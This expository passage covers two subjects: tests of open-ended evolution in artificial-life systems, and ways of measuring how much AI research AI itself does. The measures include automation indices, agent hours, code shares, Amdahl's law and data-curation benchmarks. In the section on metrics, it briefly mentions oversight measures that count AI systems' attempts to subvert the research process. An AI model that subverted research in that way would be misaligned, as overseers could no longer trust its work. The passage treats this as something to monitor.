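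In *Passing the ALife test* (2001), Channon rejected both of Maley's claims. Urmodel 3 had less new activity than its shadow, Urmodel 4 had lower mean activity than its shadow, and Maley had examined only their early growth. Channon then reported that another system, Geb, had passed the test.

Geb is a 20-by-20 grid in which at most 400 agents reproduce, fight, turn and move. Each agent acts through a neural network that develops from its genes. Geb has no fitness score, so selection comes entirely from what the agents do to each other. As components, Channon used parts of the genetic rules that build the networks, and counted only rules that an agent actually used. In a typical run of 6 million steps, with more than 580 million births, total and mean activity rose much faster than in the shadow, and new activity stayed positive. Diversity was bounded because Geb limits the number of agents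 and the size of their networks, so the growth came from mean activity. Bedau and colleagues had mentioned this possibility but never observed it. Channon made this pattern a subclass of class 3.

After Geb passed the test, Channon looked for flaws in it and found two. The shadow starts out identical to the real run but drifts away from it, so after millions of steps it no longer shows what random selection would do to the real population. Also, a single component that survives forever can raise mean activity without limit. When Channon used the median instead, the difference between Geb and its shadow appeared to level off. But the shadow still drifted, so this result was no more reliable than the earlier pass.

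Channon fixed both problems in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006). Every 1,000 steps, the new procedure compares the components in the real and shadow runs, then resets the shadow to match the real run. A component gains a point if it is still in the real run but not the shadow, loses a point if it is still in the shadow but not the real run, and gains nothing if it is still in both. A component that survives ten checks in the real run but is lost from the shadow in four of them scores 4 instead of 10.

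These scores also provide a threshold for deciding which components are useful. If a component has no effect on survival, its score should fall as often as it rises, so the lowest score in a run shows how far chance alone can move a score. In 20 runs of Geb, no score fell as low as −30, so Channon treated components as useful once they reached +30.

Geb also passed the stricter test in 15 of the 20 runs, with median activity still growing. In three of the other runs the population nearly died out, and in two the only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon blamed these failures on the small population size. A harder problem was interpreting what had evolved. The early winners turned in tight circles while fighting and reproducing, but Channon couldn't work out the strategies of most later agents. The statistics are good evidence that useful components kept accumulating, but not that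 the agents became more capable in any way a person would recognise.

### Measuring one property at a time

Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, in *The MODES Toolbox* (2019), treat open-endedness as a matter of degree and measure four parts of it separately:

- Change is the number of components that pass a filter now but didn't at the previous check.
- Novelty is the number that pass now and have never passed before.
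- Complexity is the largest number of meaningful instructions in any genome that passes. An instruction is meaningful if replacing it with a blank lowers the organism's fitness.
- Ecology combines how many kinds coexist with how evenly they share the population. It is the sum of −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*, where *p* is each kind's share. Four equally common kinds score 2, but if one kind makes up 97% of the population and three others 1% each, the score is only 0.24.

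The filter is an alternative to a shadow run that needs less computation. The researcher tags every organism at some moment, waits a set number of generations, and keeps only those that still have living descendants. Some lineages pass the filter by luck. Without selection, a median of 2*N* generations pass before all the organisms in an asexual population of size *N* descend from a single individual. Dolson and colleagues mostly waited *N* generations, because selection shortens this time.

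The measures were tested on simple 20-bit genomes and on Avida. With the 20-bit genomes, rewarding organisms for being different increased change but not novelty, because the population kept returning to genomes it had already tried. A higher mutation rate increased both change and novelty but reduced complexity. In Avida without tasks, complexity rose and then fell, probably because shorter code copies faster. With logic tasks, complexity was still rising at the end of the runs, though novelty was gradually declining.

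A single score would have hidden these differences. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) likewise found that novelty, complexity, and adaptation were only loosely linked, so progress in one is weak evidence of progress in the others.

### Different kinds of open-endedness

Researchers have also meant different things by "open-ended". *Open-Ended Evolution* (2016), by Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, reports on a 2015 workshop in York where participants distinguished the ongoing generation of adaptive novelty from the ongoing growth of complexity. After two more workshops, *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) regrouped the categories into four "Tokyo types". Type 1 is the ongoing production of interesting new kinds of entities and interactions. Type 2 is ongoing improvement in the ability to evolve. Type 3 is a continuing series of major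 transitions, such as single cells joining to form multicellular organisms, and type 4 is the evolution of meaning. Researchers still don't fully agree on a definition, as *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) points out.

Channon, in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (2024), sets out five steps:

1. Calculate total activity without a shadow. If it levels off, the system has failed and there is no need to go on.
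2. Build a shadow, reset it regularly and score each component against it.
3. Check that new activity stays positive and that total and median activity keep growing.
4. Raise the system's physical limits, such as its memory or population size, and check that the ceiling on diversity or complexity rises as well.
5. Measure how quickly that ceiling rises.

Geb was the only artificial system to have passed step 3. It also passed step 4, but step 5 showed that its complexity rose only with the logarithm of its limits. Channon calculated that if this continued, a world with room for 6.4 quadrillion agents would produce at most about 53 active genes per agent. The worm *C. elegans* has about 20,000 genes. A system can therefore keep improving without any known limit and still improve too slowly to be useful. The last two steps are the most relevant to AI developers, who can usually buy more computing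 power and need to know how much improvement it will bring.

### Novelty according to an observer

Activity statistics depend on someone choosing the components beforehand. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) explains that this is a problem because an open-ended system eventually does things that its observers' current model doesn't cover, and any measure based on that model then fails. Some researchers have therefore turned to foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data, to judge whether a system's output is new.

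Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, call their method ASAL. They take pictures of a simulation as it runs and give them to CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP converts each picture into a list of numbers, *v<sub>T</sub>*, so that similar pictures get similar lists. The score is then

average over *T* of (the highest similarity between *v<sub>T</sub>* and any earlier *v<sub>T′</sub>*)

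and a lower score means more novelty. Suppose that the second picture has a similarity of 0.9 to the first, and the third has similarities of 0.6 to the first and 0.8 to the second. The score is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. Using the closest earlier picture means that a simulation can't earn a good score by cycling, because each picture it returns to has a near-perfect match. By searching for low scores, Kumar and colleagues found cellular automata that they consider open-ended in the way Conway's Game of Life is.

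ASAL doesn't need a list of components, but it has no shadow, so it can't distinguish adaptation from other kinds of change. Its results also depend on which differences the model detects. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), a study of novelty in AI agents' writing, cautions that this kind of distance also responds to topic, genre, length and phrasing. An agent could therefore appear inventive just by changing the subject. Comparing the model's judgments with people's is a sensible precaution, and *TerraLingua* (2026) did this for an AI observer that scores novelty among language-model agents.

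Novelty is also too easy to produce, since random noise never repeats itself. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a system as open-ended for a particular observer only if its output is both novel and learnable. The observer sees the outputs up to time *t* and predicts the output at a later time *T*. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the prediction error and E its expected value.

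Novel: for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T′* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

Learnable: for every *t* < *t′* < *T*, E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

In other words, there is always a later output that is harder to predict from what the observer knows now, but seeing more of the history always makes a given output easier to predict. A television showing random noise fails the first condition because the observer soon learns the odds for each pixel, and after that nothing gets harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, the output stays novel but isn't learnable, because watching the old channels doesn't help predict the next one.

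Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which can't learn from them, or for an alien who already knows everything in them. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the measure of error in advance, without knowledge of the system. They also allow a time limit, as in their example of AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to plateau after about a month of training, so they call it open-ended over that horizon.

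This definition suits AI research better than one based on births and deaths, but it is awkward to apply with people as the observers. If AI systems surpassed people and their research became too difficult for people to follow, people would no longer find it learnable, even if it was progressing faster than ever.

### Four practical rules

The result depends on which components researchers track, so they should choose them before seeing the results and try more than one level. People share many genes with mice and flies, so a useful gene's counter can keep rising after a species that carries it goes extinct and that species' own counter stops. Channon avoided tracking whole genotypes in Geb because they constantly change in ways that don't affect the agent, and each change would start a new counter. For AI R&D, the components could be lines of code, training methods or whole models. Old code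 often survives because nobody has bothered to delete it, so its age would be weak evidence of its usefulness.

A finite run can't prove that growth is unbounded. Bedau and colleagues call a quantity unbounded only if its highest value so far, divided by time, stays above zero as time goes to infinity. This standard is so demanding that the example power law for bacterial fitness counts as bounded even though it has no ceiling. Dividing it by time gives 0.000148 at generation 10,000 and 0.0000186 at generation 100,000, and the result keeps falling towards zero. Dolson and colleagues recommend fitting several curves and extrapolating the best one, which would class the same power law as unbounded. A report should therefore state which definition it uses and how long the run lasted.

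A trivial system can satisfy any single measure. Chrystopher Nehaniv defined open-ended evolution as unlimited growth in a measure of complexity, then showed that a trivial system met the definition. Requiring several measures at once makes this harder. Stout and Spector tried to get deliberately unlifelike systems into class 3 using random drift, fixed goals and goals that changed at regular intervals, but none of the systems reached it under Channon's version of the test. Looking at what a system has produced is still worthwhile, because Maley could not have known from the measures alone that Urmodel 3 was dull.

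Finally, these tests need a control. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) ran 20 simulations of a world whose agents eat one another, each for 2 million steps. Judging the curves by eye, they found that total activity seemed unbounded in 8 runs, bounded in 4 and unclear in 8. After they subtracted the activity of a regularly reset shadow, a control with random selection, activity was bounded in all 20 runs and new activity was almost always zero. Without the shadow, they could have reported eight promising runs. They tracked individual genes, and tracking species might give a different result. For AI agents that modify themselves, the equivalent control is to choose at random which modifications to keep.

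## Counting how much AI research is done by AI

The automation share is a fraction, so a company needs a list of all the work in AI R&D, as well as a record of what AI did, to measure it. The company lists the tasks, rates how much of each one AI does, decides how much each task counts towards the total, and repeats this a few months later. The choice of tasks and weights can determine the result, just as the choice of components in artificial life can determine whether a system seems to keep evolving.

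### A list of tasks and a scale

Economists usually track automation by breaking jobs down into tasks. Their standard source is O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US jobs. It is too coarse for AI research, according to Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Its closest job is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task listed there, analysing problems and developing solutions involving hardware and software, covers almost everything an AI engineer does.

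In June 2026 Epoch AI published a list of its own, drawn from a literature review and brainstorming. It has more than sixty tasks in six categories:

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
- Design: research ideas and engineering plans
- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and the systems that serve models to users
- Analyze: experiments, models, their use after release, and outside research
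- Communicate: findings, feedback, progress and decisions

Epoch AI split a task if AI might take over some parts of it much earlier than others. It took particular care with tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them. It considered sorting tasks by training stage, but tasks such as writing code for experiments would then have appeared several times.

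Epoch AI rated current AI systems on each task from 0 to 5:

| Rating | AI's part in the task |
|---:|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Marginal: handy for looking things up or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large pieces under close direction, while a person makes the decisions |
| 4 | Leads: does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
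| 5 | Autonomous: needs little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI describes these ratings as quite subjective. They are also ranks rather than amounts, so an average can mislead. If AI is autonomous on half of a company's tasks and marginal on the other half, the average is 3, the same as if it collaborated on everything. The share of work at or above a chosen level is easier to interpret.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

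Anthropic has applied this kind of measurement to its own research with its R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company sampled its staff to learn what work they did, collected about 15,000 tasks, and arranged them into 542 nodes. It then froze the list so that each later round rates the same tasks. Statisticians measure inflation in a similar way, pricing the same basket of goods every month so that a change in its cost reflects prices rather than shopping habits.

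Claude does the rating. It acts as an investigator, gathering evidence about how people and AI carry out a task, and as a judge, deciding the level of AI involvement.

By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, and did none fully autonomously. A company could truthfully report any of these three numbers as its automation share.

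The step from "collaborates" to "leads" matters because AI could start making more consequential decisions, including about the direction of research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But on Epoch AI's scale, which has levels with the same names, AI can lead a task that a person chose and will have to approve. So the 26% doesn't mean that Claude sets the direction for a quarter of Anthropic's research.

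It is also hard to infer from the index's rise since February how much AI ability has improved. If many tasks were just below the border between "collaborates" and "leads" in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all across it. The same amount of improvement now could leave the index almost unchanged if few tasks are near the border.

When Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of its staff, they matched exactly 59% of the time, whereas pairs of staff agreed only 35% of the time. This is some evidence that Claude is a good judge, but much of the agreement could be due to chance, because most of the work is at a single level. Suppose that 64% is at "collaborates", 26% at "leads" and 10% lower down, in line with the August results. Two judges who picked ratings at random in these proportions would still agree 0.64<sup>2</sup> + 0.26<sup>2</sup> + 0.10<sup>2</sup> = 49%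 of the time. If the tasks in Anthropic's comparison had a similar mix, 59% is only somewhat better than chance. The 35% agreement between staff also suggests that they understood the levels differently, so their ratings aren't a firm standard for judging Claude's.

A constant bias would distort the level more than the trend. If Claude always overrates AI's part a little, 26% is too high, but the bias can't explain the rise from under 1%. This holds only while the judge stays the same. If a company switches to a newer judge between rounds, it should have both models rate the same round to measure how much the switch changes the result.

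Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators enough access to check metrics like this one. METR has since examined the company's internal data for its assessment of the pace of research, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### The same ratings under different weights

In this made-up example, a laboratory has one task in each of Epoch AI's categories. The ratings stay the same, but the last four columns weight the tasks differently. All weights are percentages.

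| Task | Rating | Equal weights | Staff time before AI | Staff time now | Agents' output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Decide | 1 | 16.7 | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| Design | 3 | 16.7 | 15 | 30 | 4 |
| Build | 4 | 16.7 | 40 | 10 | 65 |
| Run | 4 | 16.7 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Analyze | 3 | 16.7 | 15 | 25 | 8 |
| Communicate | 2 | 16.7 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| **Share that AI leads** | | **33%** | **60%** | **15%** | **85%** |

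AI leads two of the six tasks, Build and Run, but its share of the work can be anything from 15% to 85%.

Equal weights make the result depend on how someone divided the work into tasks. If the laboratory split Build into three tasks with the same rating, AI would lead four tasks out of eight, and its share would rise from 33% to 50%. Under weighting by current staff time, a task counts for less as AI takes it over, because people stop spending time on it. Weighting by agents' output has the opposite bias, since it gives most weight to the tasks agents already do.

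Staff time before AI is the best of the four for measuring how much of the old work AI has taken over. However, an hour spent choosing the next big training run still counts the same as an hour spent fixing a script. Weighting tasks by importance would solve this, but it would require working out how much each task contributes to the next model.

### Agent hours at OpenAI

OpenAI published its measurements eleven days before Anthropic did. It reported 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this means 24.8 hours of agent runtime for every eight-hour human day, including agents that other agents started. Agents therefore account for 3.1 / 4.1, or 76%, of the combined hours. This is not their share of the research, because an agent can spend an hour on something a person would finish in ten minutes, or the reverse. If OpenAI's next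 model did the same tasks in half the time, the ratio would fall to 1.55 even though AI was doing as much as before.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agent hours at the company outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1 by August. This doesn't show that Anthropic is twice as automated as OpenAI, because Wilmers and colleagues counted interactive agents across the whole company, while OpenAI counted all the agents it could track in its research organisation. On one index, Claude leads only 26% of AI R&D, so a company can have many more agent hours than human hours while people still direct most of the work.

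The trend within one company is more informative. Total agent runtime in OpenAI's research organisation was less than total human labour until June 2026, so it more than tripled relative to human labour within about three months. But use is very uneven. In mid-August the median researcher used over $600 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth.

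OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's categories, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. Every category has grown since, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning is still a very small fraction. The breakdown shows how agents divide their effort between kinds of work, but not how much of each kind is done by agents rather than people. A decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines, so planning might account for little of AI's output even if AI did all of it. OpenAI's description of how its researchers work is better evidence that people still do the planning.

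The record of interventions comes closest to a rating of human involvement. People stepped in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so most of these would rate below "autonomous" on Epoch AI's scale. But a one-line clarification counts the same as getting the AI unstuck, and the record covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over and that had a clear outcome. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded.

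Some useful evidence came from outside the agents' logs. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance has fallen in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers have also posted fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels. This shows that people no longer do some of the work they used to do, but not what percentage of the research AI does.

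### Shares of code

The most widely quoted measure is the share of code that AI writes, such as the figure of more than 80% for Anthropic in May 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of the code on the team that develops Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 50% of new code for Google.

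AI's share of the code can rise without AI taking over any of the work engineers already did. Suppose that engineers write 100 lines a day, and an agent then adds 900 lines of small tools that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the engineers still write their 100 lines. An October 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a similar point. It argued that if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes low-value code easy to produce.

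The volume of code can also overstate productivity gains. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Companies may also differ in whether they count all new code or only merged code, and they need a rule for lines that an agent wrote and a person then changed.

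### Other signs of automation

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, which they intend companies to use together because each has weaknesses that others can make up for. Six of them look at how a company works in practice:

| Metric | Possible sign of automation | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | People spend less time writing code and more time directing and reviewing AI | Company priorities may have changed |
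| High-stakes decisions | Staff adopt AI recommendations with little change | Staff may play down AI's part |
| Number of researchers | The company needs fewer of them | Funding or the job market may have changed |
| Use of computing power | More goes to agents inside the company | Demand from customers may have changed |
| Capital share | Computing takes a larger part of the research budget | Training runs may have become bigger, or chips more expensive |
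| Permission lists | AI can take more actions without approval | People may approve actions without really checking them |

A company would measure how researchers spend their time by installing software that uses AI to classify what is on each person's screen. This would show whether the job has changed, which benchmarks can't show. It would miss time people spend thinking away from their desks, and staff may well object on privacy grounds.

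The capital share is the easiest to calculate:

Capital share = computing costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100

Suppose that a laboratory spends $800 million on computing and $200 million on staff, so its capital share is 80%. If it then doubles its computing budget to train a larger model, the share rises to 1,600 / 1,800 = 89%, even though AI has not taken over any of the staff's work. To distinguish automation from larger training runs, Chan and colleagues suggest looking at what the computing power is used for. A shift towards running agents inside the company is better evidence of automation than a bigger training run. Computing use is also one of the inputs to AI R&D that outsiders can most easily verify, which Anthropic gave as a reason for including it among its own measurements.

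The number of researchers could even rise as automation advances. While AI still needs people for some essential steps, each researcher can get more done and becomes more valuable, so a company may hire more of them.

Chan and colleagues' other metrics cover what AI can do in tests, how much faster staff believe it makes them, how quickly training becomes more efficient, and how well people oversee AI's work. The oversight metrics include the rate of defects in AI's output and the number of times AI systems try to subvert the research process. A high automation share is more worrying if defects are also rising.

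Companies would collect most of this data themselves, and they might exaggerate their automation to impress investors. Chan and colleagues point out that companies might also understate it to avoid government intervention.

### Amdahl's law

Even an accurate automation share doesn't tell us how much faster research is going. Amdahl's law gives the relationship under simple conditions. If tasks that used to take up a share *p* of the total time become *s* times faster, then

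speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

If AI takes over 90 days' worth of the work in a project that used to last 100 days, and is ten times as fast as people, its part takes 9 days and the remaining human part takes 10. The project then lasts 19 days, making it 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI were infinitely fast, the 10 human days would remain, so the project can never become more than 10 times as fast.

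The last few percentage points of automation therefore matter more than the first. Automating half the work can at most double the speed of a project. Going from 90% to 95% raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 20 times, and reaching 99% raises it to 100 times. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could take over nearly all research tasks without much effect on progress, because one remaining human activity, such as setting the direction of research, limits the pace. Automating that activity could then speed up progress greatly while barely changing the metrics of automation.

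If Anthropic's percentages were shares of working time, doing the 26% that Claude leads instantly would speed up the work by a factor of only 1 / 0.74 = 1.35. But Claude also collaborates on most of the other work. If it also made another 64% twice as fast and left the remaining 10% unchanged, 100 days of work would take 32 + 10 = 42 days, a speed-up of 2.4. These speeds are invented, but they show how much the overall speed-up depends on the tasks that AI helps with but does not lead.

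The formula's weights should be the shares of staff time before AI from the earlier table, which give a maximum speed-up of 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. Using the 85% from agents' output instead would give 1 / 0.15 = 6.7.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the slowest step at Anthropic has moved from writing code to reviewing it, which the company called a textbook example of Amdahl's law. The systems that automatically test each code change also came under strain. Test jobs rose 25-fold in six months, and Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* describes how engineers patched the test-selection service three times before they found a lasting solution. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

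Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work stays the same and that people do their part one step after another. Neither is quite true of research. When experiments become easy to run, a laboratory can try fifty ideas instead of spending a month choosing the best one, so AI can partly make up for a shortage of human judgment. But agents create work for people, such as checking results, which adds to the slow part. Waiting for training runs is also slow, and writing code faster doesn't shorten the wait.

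### Tasks that are not in the basket

A frozen list leaves out work that began later. In the comments on a Redwood Research post, one reader called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because it ignores how AI changes what a company works on. There is evidence that it does. According to *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a summary of a staff study, 27% of the work people did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Wilmers and colleagues describe employees turning to "meta-work", building tools to track their agents and monitoring what the agents do.

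These two kinds of new work move the true share in opposite directions. Suppose a frozen basket contains 100 hours of work, of which AI leads 26. If agents then create 20 hours of checking for people, AI leads 26 hours out of 120, or 22%. If AI also leads 40 hours of exploratory work that nobody would have done before, its share rises to 66 hours out of 160, or 41%, while the frozen index stays at 26% throughout.

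Work that people would not have done without AI may not deserve to count in full. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one type of error to a thousandth of its earlier rate. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. If the company counted it as four years of research labour, AI's share of the total would jump. But Anthropic had not assigned anyone to spend four years on the job, presumably because it wasn't worth that much labour.

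Freezing the basket keeps the results comparable. If Anthropic had drawn up a new list in August, staff might have named more tasks that suit Claude because they had begun to organise their work around it. The share would then have risen even if Claude had become no better at anything on the February list. With the same tasks in both months, the change has to come from how people and AI do them, or from the judge.

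A company can keep this advantage and still update its list of tasks. Every year or so, it could draw up a new basket and rate both baskets in the same month. If AI leads 26% of the old basket and 22% of the new one, the four-point gap comes from the change in tasks, and the company can adjust for it when it joins the two series.

A new basket would still contain only tasks that people recognise as research. Epoch AI notes that AI systems may not need some of these tasks, such as writing a memo to summarise results, if they have other ways to share information. AI systems might also make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, and a list based on human work would miss that progress entirely.

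## Automation of data curation and architecture search

Even if AI does a large share of dataset work, the datasets may not be good. The only way to find out whether AI's work improves the next model is to train that model and test it. Researchers have done this most carefully for data curation and architecture search.

Data curation includes filtering out text that a model would learn little from, mixing sources such as code, web pages and textbooks in the right proportions, and making synthetic data, which is text that models write or rewrite. Developers also build training environments, which are tasks that a model attempts in order to learn. Each environment needs a working computer setup and a verifier, a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded.

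### A test bed in which only the data changes

If a laboratory changes its data and its model in the same month, it can't tell which change helped. A test bed solves this by fixing the starting model, the training procedure, the computing budget and the tests, so that any difference in score comes from the data. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, built one for AI agents, called Curation-Bench. In its main task, an agent chooses 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 to train a model that answers questions about images. The model averages 28.8 on eight benchmarks before this training and 37.1 after training on the whole pool, so a selection can be rated by how much of the difference it recovers:

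share recovered = (score − 28.8) / (37.1 − 28.8)

Anthropic's agent Claude Code averaged 33.7 over three sessions of ten attempts each, achieving 59% of the gain with 1.5% of the data. Random selections averaged 31.9, or 37% of the gain. But the agent's score in each session is the best of its ten attempts, so it is fairer to compare it with the best of ten random selections. That scored 32.5, or 45%, so the agent's judgment added about 14 percentage points, not 22. LESS, a published method that estimates how each example affects the test scores, reached 33.6 using about as much computing power as ten agent attempts. The agent matched good human methods but did not clearly beat them.

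Most of the agent's attempts only adjusted how much data came from each source. Giving it a list of strategies or research papers made little difference. When Kang and colleagues required every attempt to adapt a published method, the share of attempts that tried a new kind of strategy rose from 27% to 67%. One session reached a score of 34.9, higher than that of the best published selection of 100,000 examples, but another reached only 32.6.

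### A filter that learns what to keep

A filter can also learn from the effects of the data instead of following rules that people write. Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, trained a small model to rate each piece of text by how much it helps another model learn. The rater gives every text in a batch a weight, and a language model takes a training step on the weighted batch. The researchers then measure the language model's loss, or prediction error, on held-out text and calculate how changing each weight would have changed that loss. For a single step of plain gradient descent with step size *α*, the effect of text *i*'s weight on the held-out loss *L* is

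∂*L*/∂*w<sub>i</sub>* = −*α* (∇*L* · ∇*ℓ<sub>i</sub>*)

Here ∇*ℓ<sub>i</sub>* is the gradient of the loss on text *i*, and ∇*L* is the gradient of the held-out loss after the step. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on text *i* also lowers the loss on the held-out text, and the rater learns to score texts like it higher. DataRater follows the effect through two training steps.

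The rater learned to give low scores to garbled characters, scanning errors and irrelevant content. When trained on data filtered by the rater, a model with a billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training) needed up to 46.6% less computing power to match the same model trained on unfiltered data. The gains were large on two lightly filtered collections of web text and other documents, but minor on C4, which people had already cleaned.

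Training the rater takes 58.4% as much compute as training one of these models. In the best case, training the rater and the first filtered model therefore takes 0.534 + 0.584 = 1.118 times as much compute as training one unfiltered model. The rater saves compute overall only from the second filtered model, when the total is 1.652 instead of 2. The rater learned from models with 400 million parameters and also helped models with between 50 million and a billion, still far smaller than frontier models. People still choose the held-out text, and so decide what counts as good data.

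### Agents that revise their own datasets

In the larger experiments of 2026, agents did more of the work. In *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi et al., 2026), an AI system wrote cleaning instructions for different categories of web text, tried them on samples and revised them. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the cleaned data averaged 44.13 across 18 benchmarks, compared with 40.17 for one trained on the same amount of the original data. But 88% of the total improvement came from four multiple-choice benchmarks on which the model trained on the original data scored close to chance. The model trained on the cleaned data may have learned both how to answer multiple-choice questions and more of the knowledge they test.

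An agent that contributes to the loop also has to learn from its results. In *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), four agents designed training data for a fixed model on six benchmarks. In 14 of the 24 agent-benchmark combinations, a later attempt beat the first valid one. But this can happen without any learning. If an agent makes three attempts of random quality, there is a two-thirds chance that a later one beats the first.

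Meng and colleagues also report that, of the searches that continued past their best score, 78% ended below it and the rest matched it. None could have ended higher, because then the final score would have been the best. The result is a good reason to save the best model, but weak evidence about whether agents learn from feedback.

*ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could improve a model in several subjects at once. Three agents each curated data for three small models over five rounds, covering mathematics, code, finance, medicine and science. The agents saw scores on one set of questions, and the researchers judged the results on a separate held-out set. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, raised the held-out average by 2.3 points. The other two changed it by +0.6 and −0.3 points. These averages don't show some trade-offs between subjects. On one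 model, Claude Code's best round added 14.8 points in medicine but lost 4.3 in mathematics.

In seven of the nine pairings of agent and model, the best round came before the last. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that agents can't improve a model reliably, but chance alone would produce about the same number. If five rounds come in random order, the best comes before the last 80% of the time, or in 7.2 of nine pairings on average. A useful control would be an agent that makes the same number of attempts without seeing its scores. The held-out test is also narrow, since only code used a separate benchmark. In the other four subjects, the held-out questions came from the same benchmark as the feedback questions.

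### Writing tasks for a model to practise on

Building training environments still depends on experts, who write the tasks or maintain the software that generates them. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents could replace them. An agent receives an existing task and records of a particular model attempting it, and must write one new task that exercises the same weaknesses. The score multiplies three numbers:

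score = gate × difficulty × coverage

The gate is 0 if the task has a serious defect, such as a verifier that accepts wrong answers or a problem that repeats the original with new names. Difficulty is 1 only if the model solves the task in one to four of six attempts, since it learns little from tasks that it always or never solves. Coverage measures the share of the weaknesses that the new task exposes, and reaches its maximum score at 60%.

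None of the five agents averaged above 0.2 out of 1 with 45 minutes per task. They usually found the right weaknesses, but 75% to 85% of their tasks were too easy or too hard. With three hours per task, the best agent, Kimi K3, rose from 0.184 to 0.541, while the cost of a usable task barely changed, from $11.88 to $12.62. Agents can therefore do this work if they have time to try their drafts on the model. Luo and colleagues did not train a model on the tasks, so it is still unknown whether the tasks fix the weaknesses. People also wrote the original tasks and decided what makes a new one acceptable.

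### Model collapse

If AI produces most of the training data, each model may learn largely from the output of earlier ones. Repeating this can cause model collapse, in which rare material disappears and the output becomes less varied and less accurate. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li et al., 2026) lists this degradation as one of the limits on improving models through data, along with the finite supply of human text.

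A simple calculation shows why the original data matters. Suppose that a model perfectly learns how common each kind of text is in its training set, then writes *N* new texts at random in those proportions. The next model trains only on these. Let *H* be the chance that two random picks from the training set are of different kinds. On average, each generation reduces it to

*H*<sub>next</sub> = *H* (1 − 1/*N*)

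Biologists use the same formula for a population of *N* asexual organisms in which chance alone decides which ones reproduce, as in a shadow run without mutation. With *N* = 100, an average of 37% of the variety remains after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500. Rare kinds disappear first. A kind that makes up 1% of the texts has a 37% chance of being absent from the next 100 texts, and once it's gone, no later model can learn it.

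Now suppose the laboratory keeps the original texts and adds each new batch to them. The *k*th batch is only 1/*k* of the pool, so its random errors matter less as *k* grows, and adding it multiplies variety by 1 − 1/(*Nk*<sup>2</sup>). These losses shrink so quickly that 99.4% of the variety remains however many generations follow. But the pool keeps growing, so a laboratory with a fixed budget can train on only part of it.

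Real models also make systematic errors, which models trained on their output can learn. But laboratories can filter that output. A verifier that rejects wrong answers adds information, though a filter that accepts only a few kinds of answer itself reduces variety. A laboratory can watch for collapse by tracking rare kinds of text separately, because an average score may hardly change while they disappear.

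### The random search baseline

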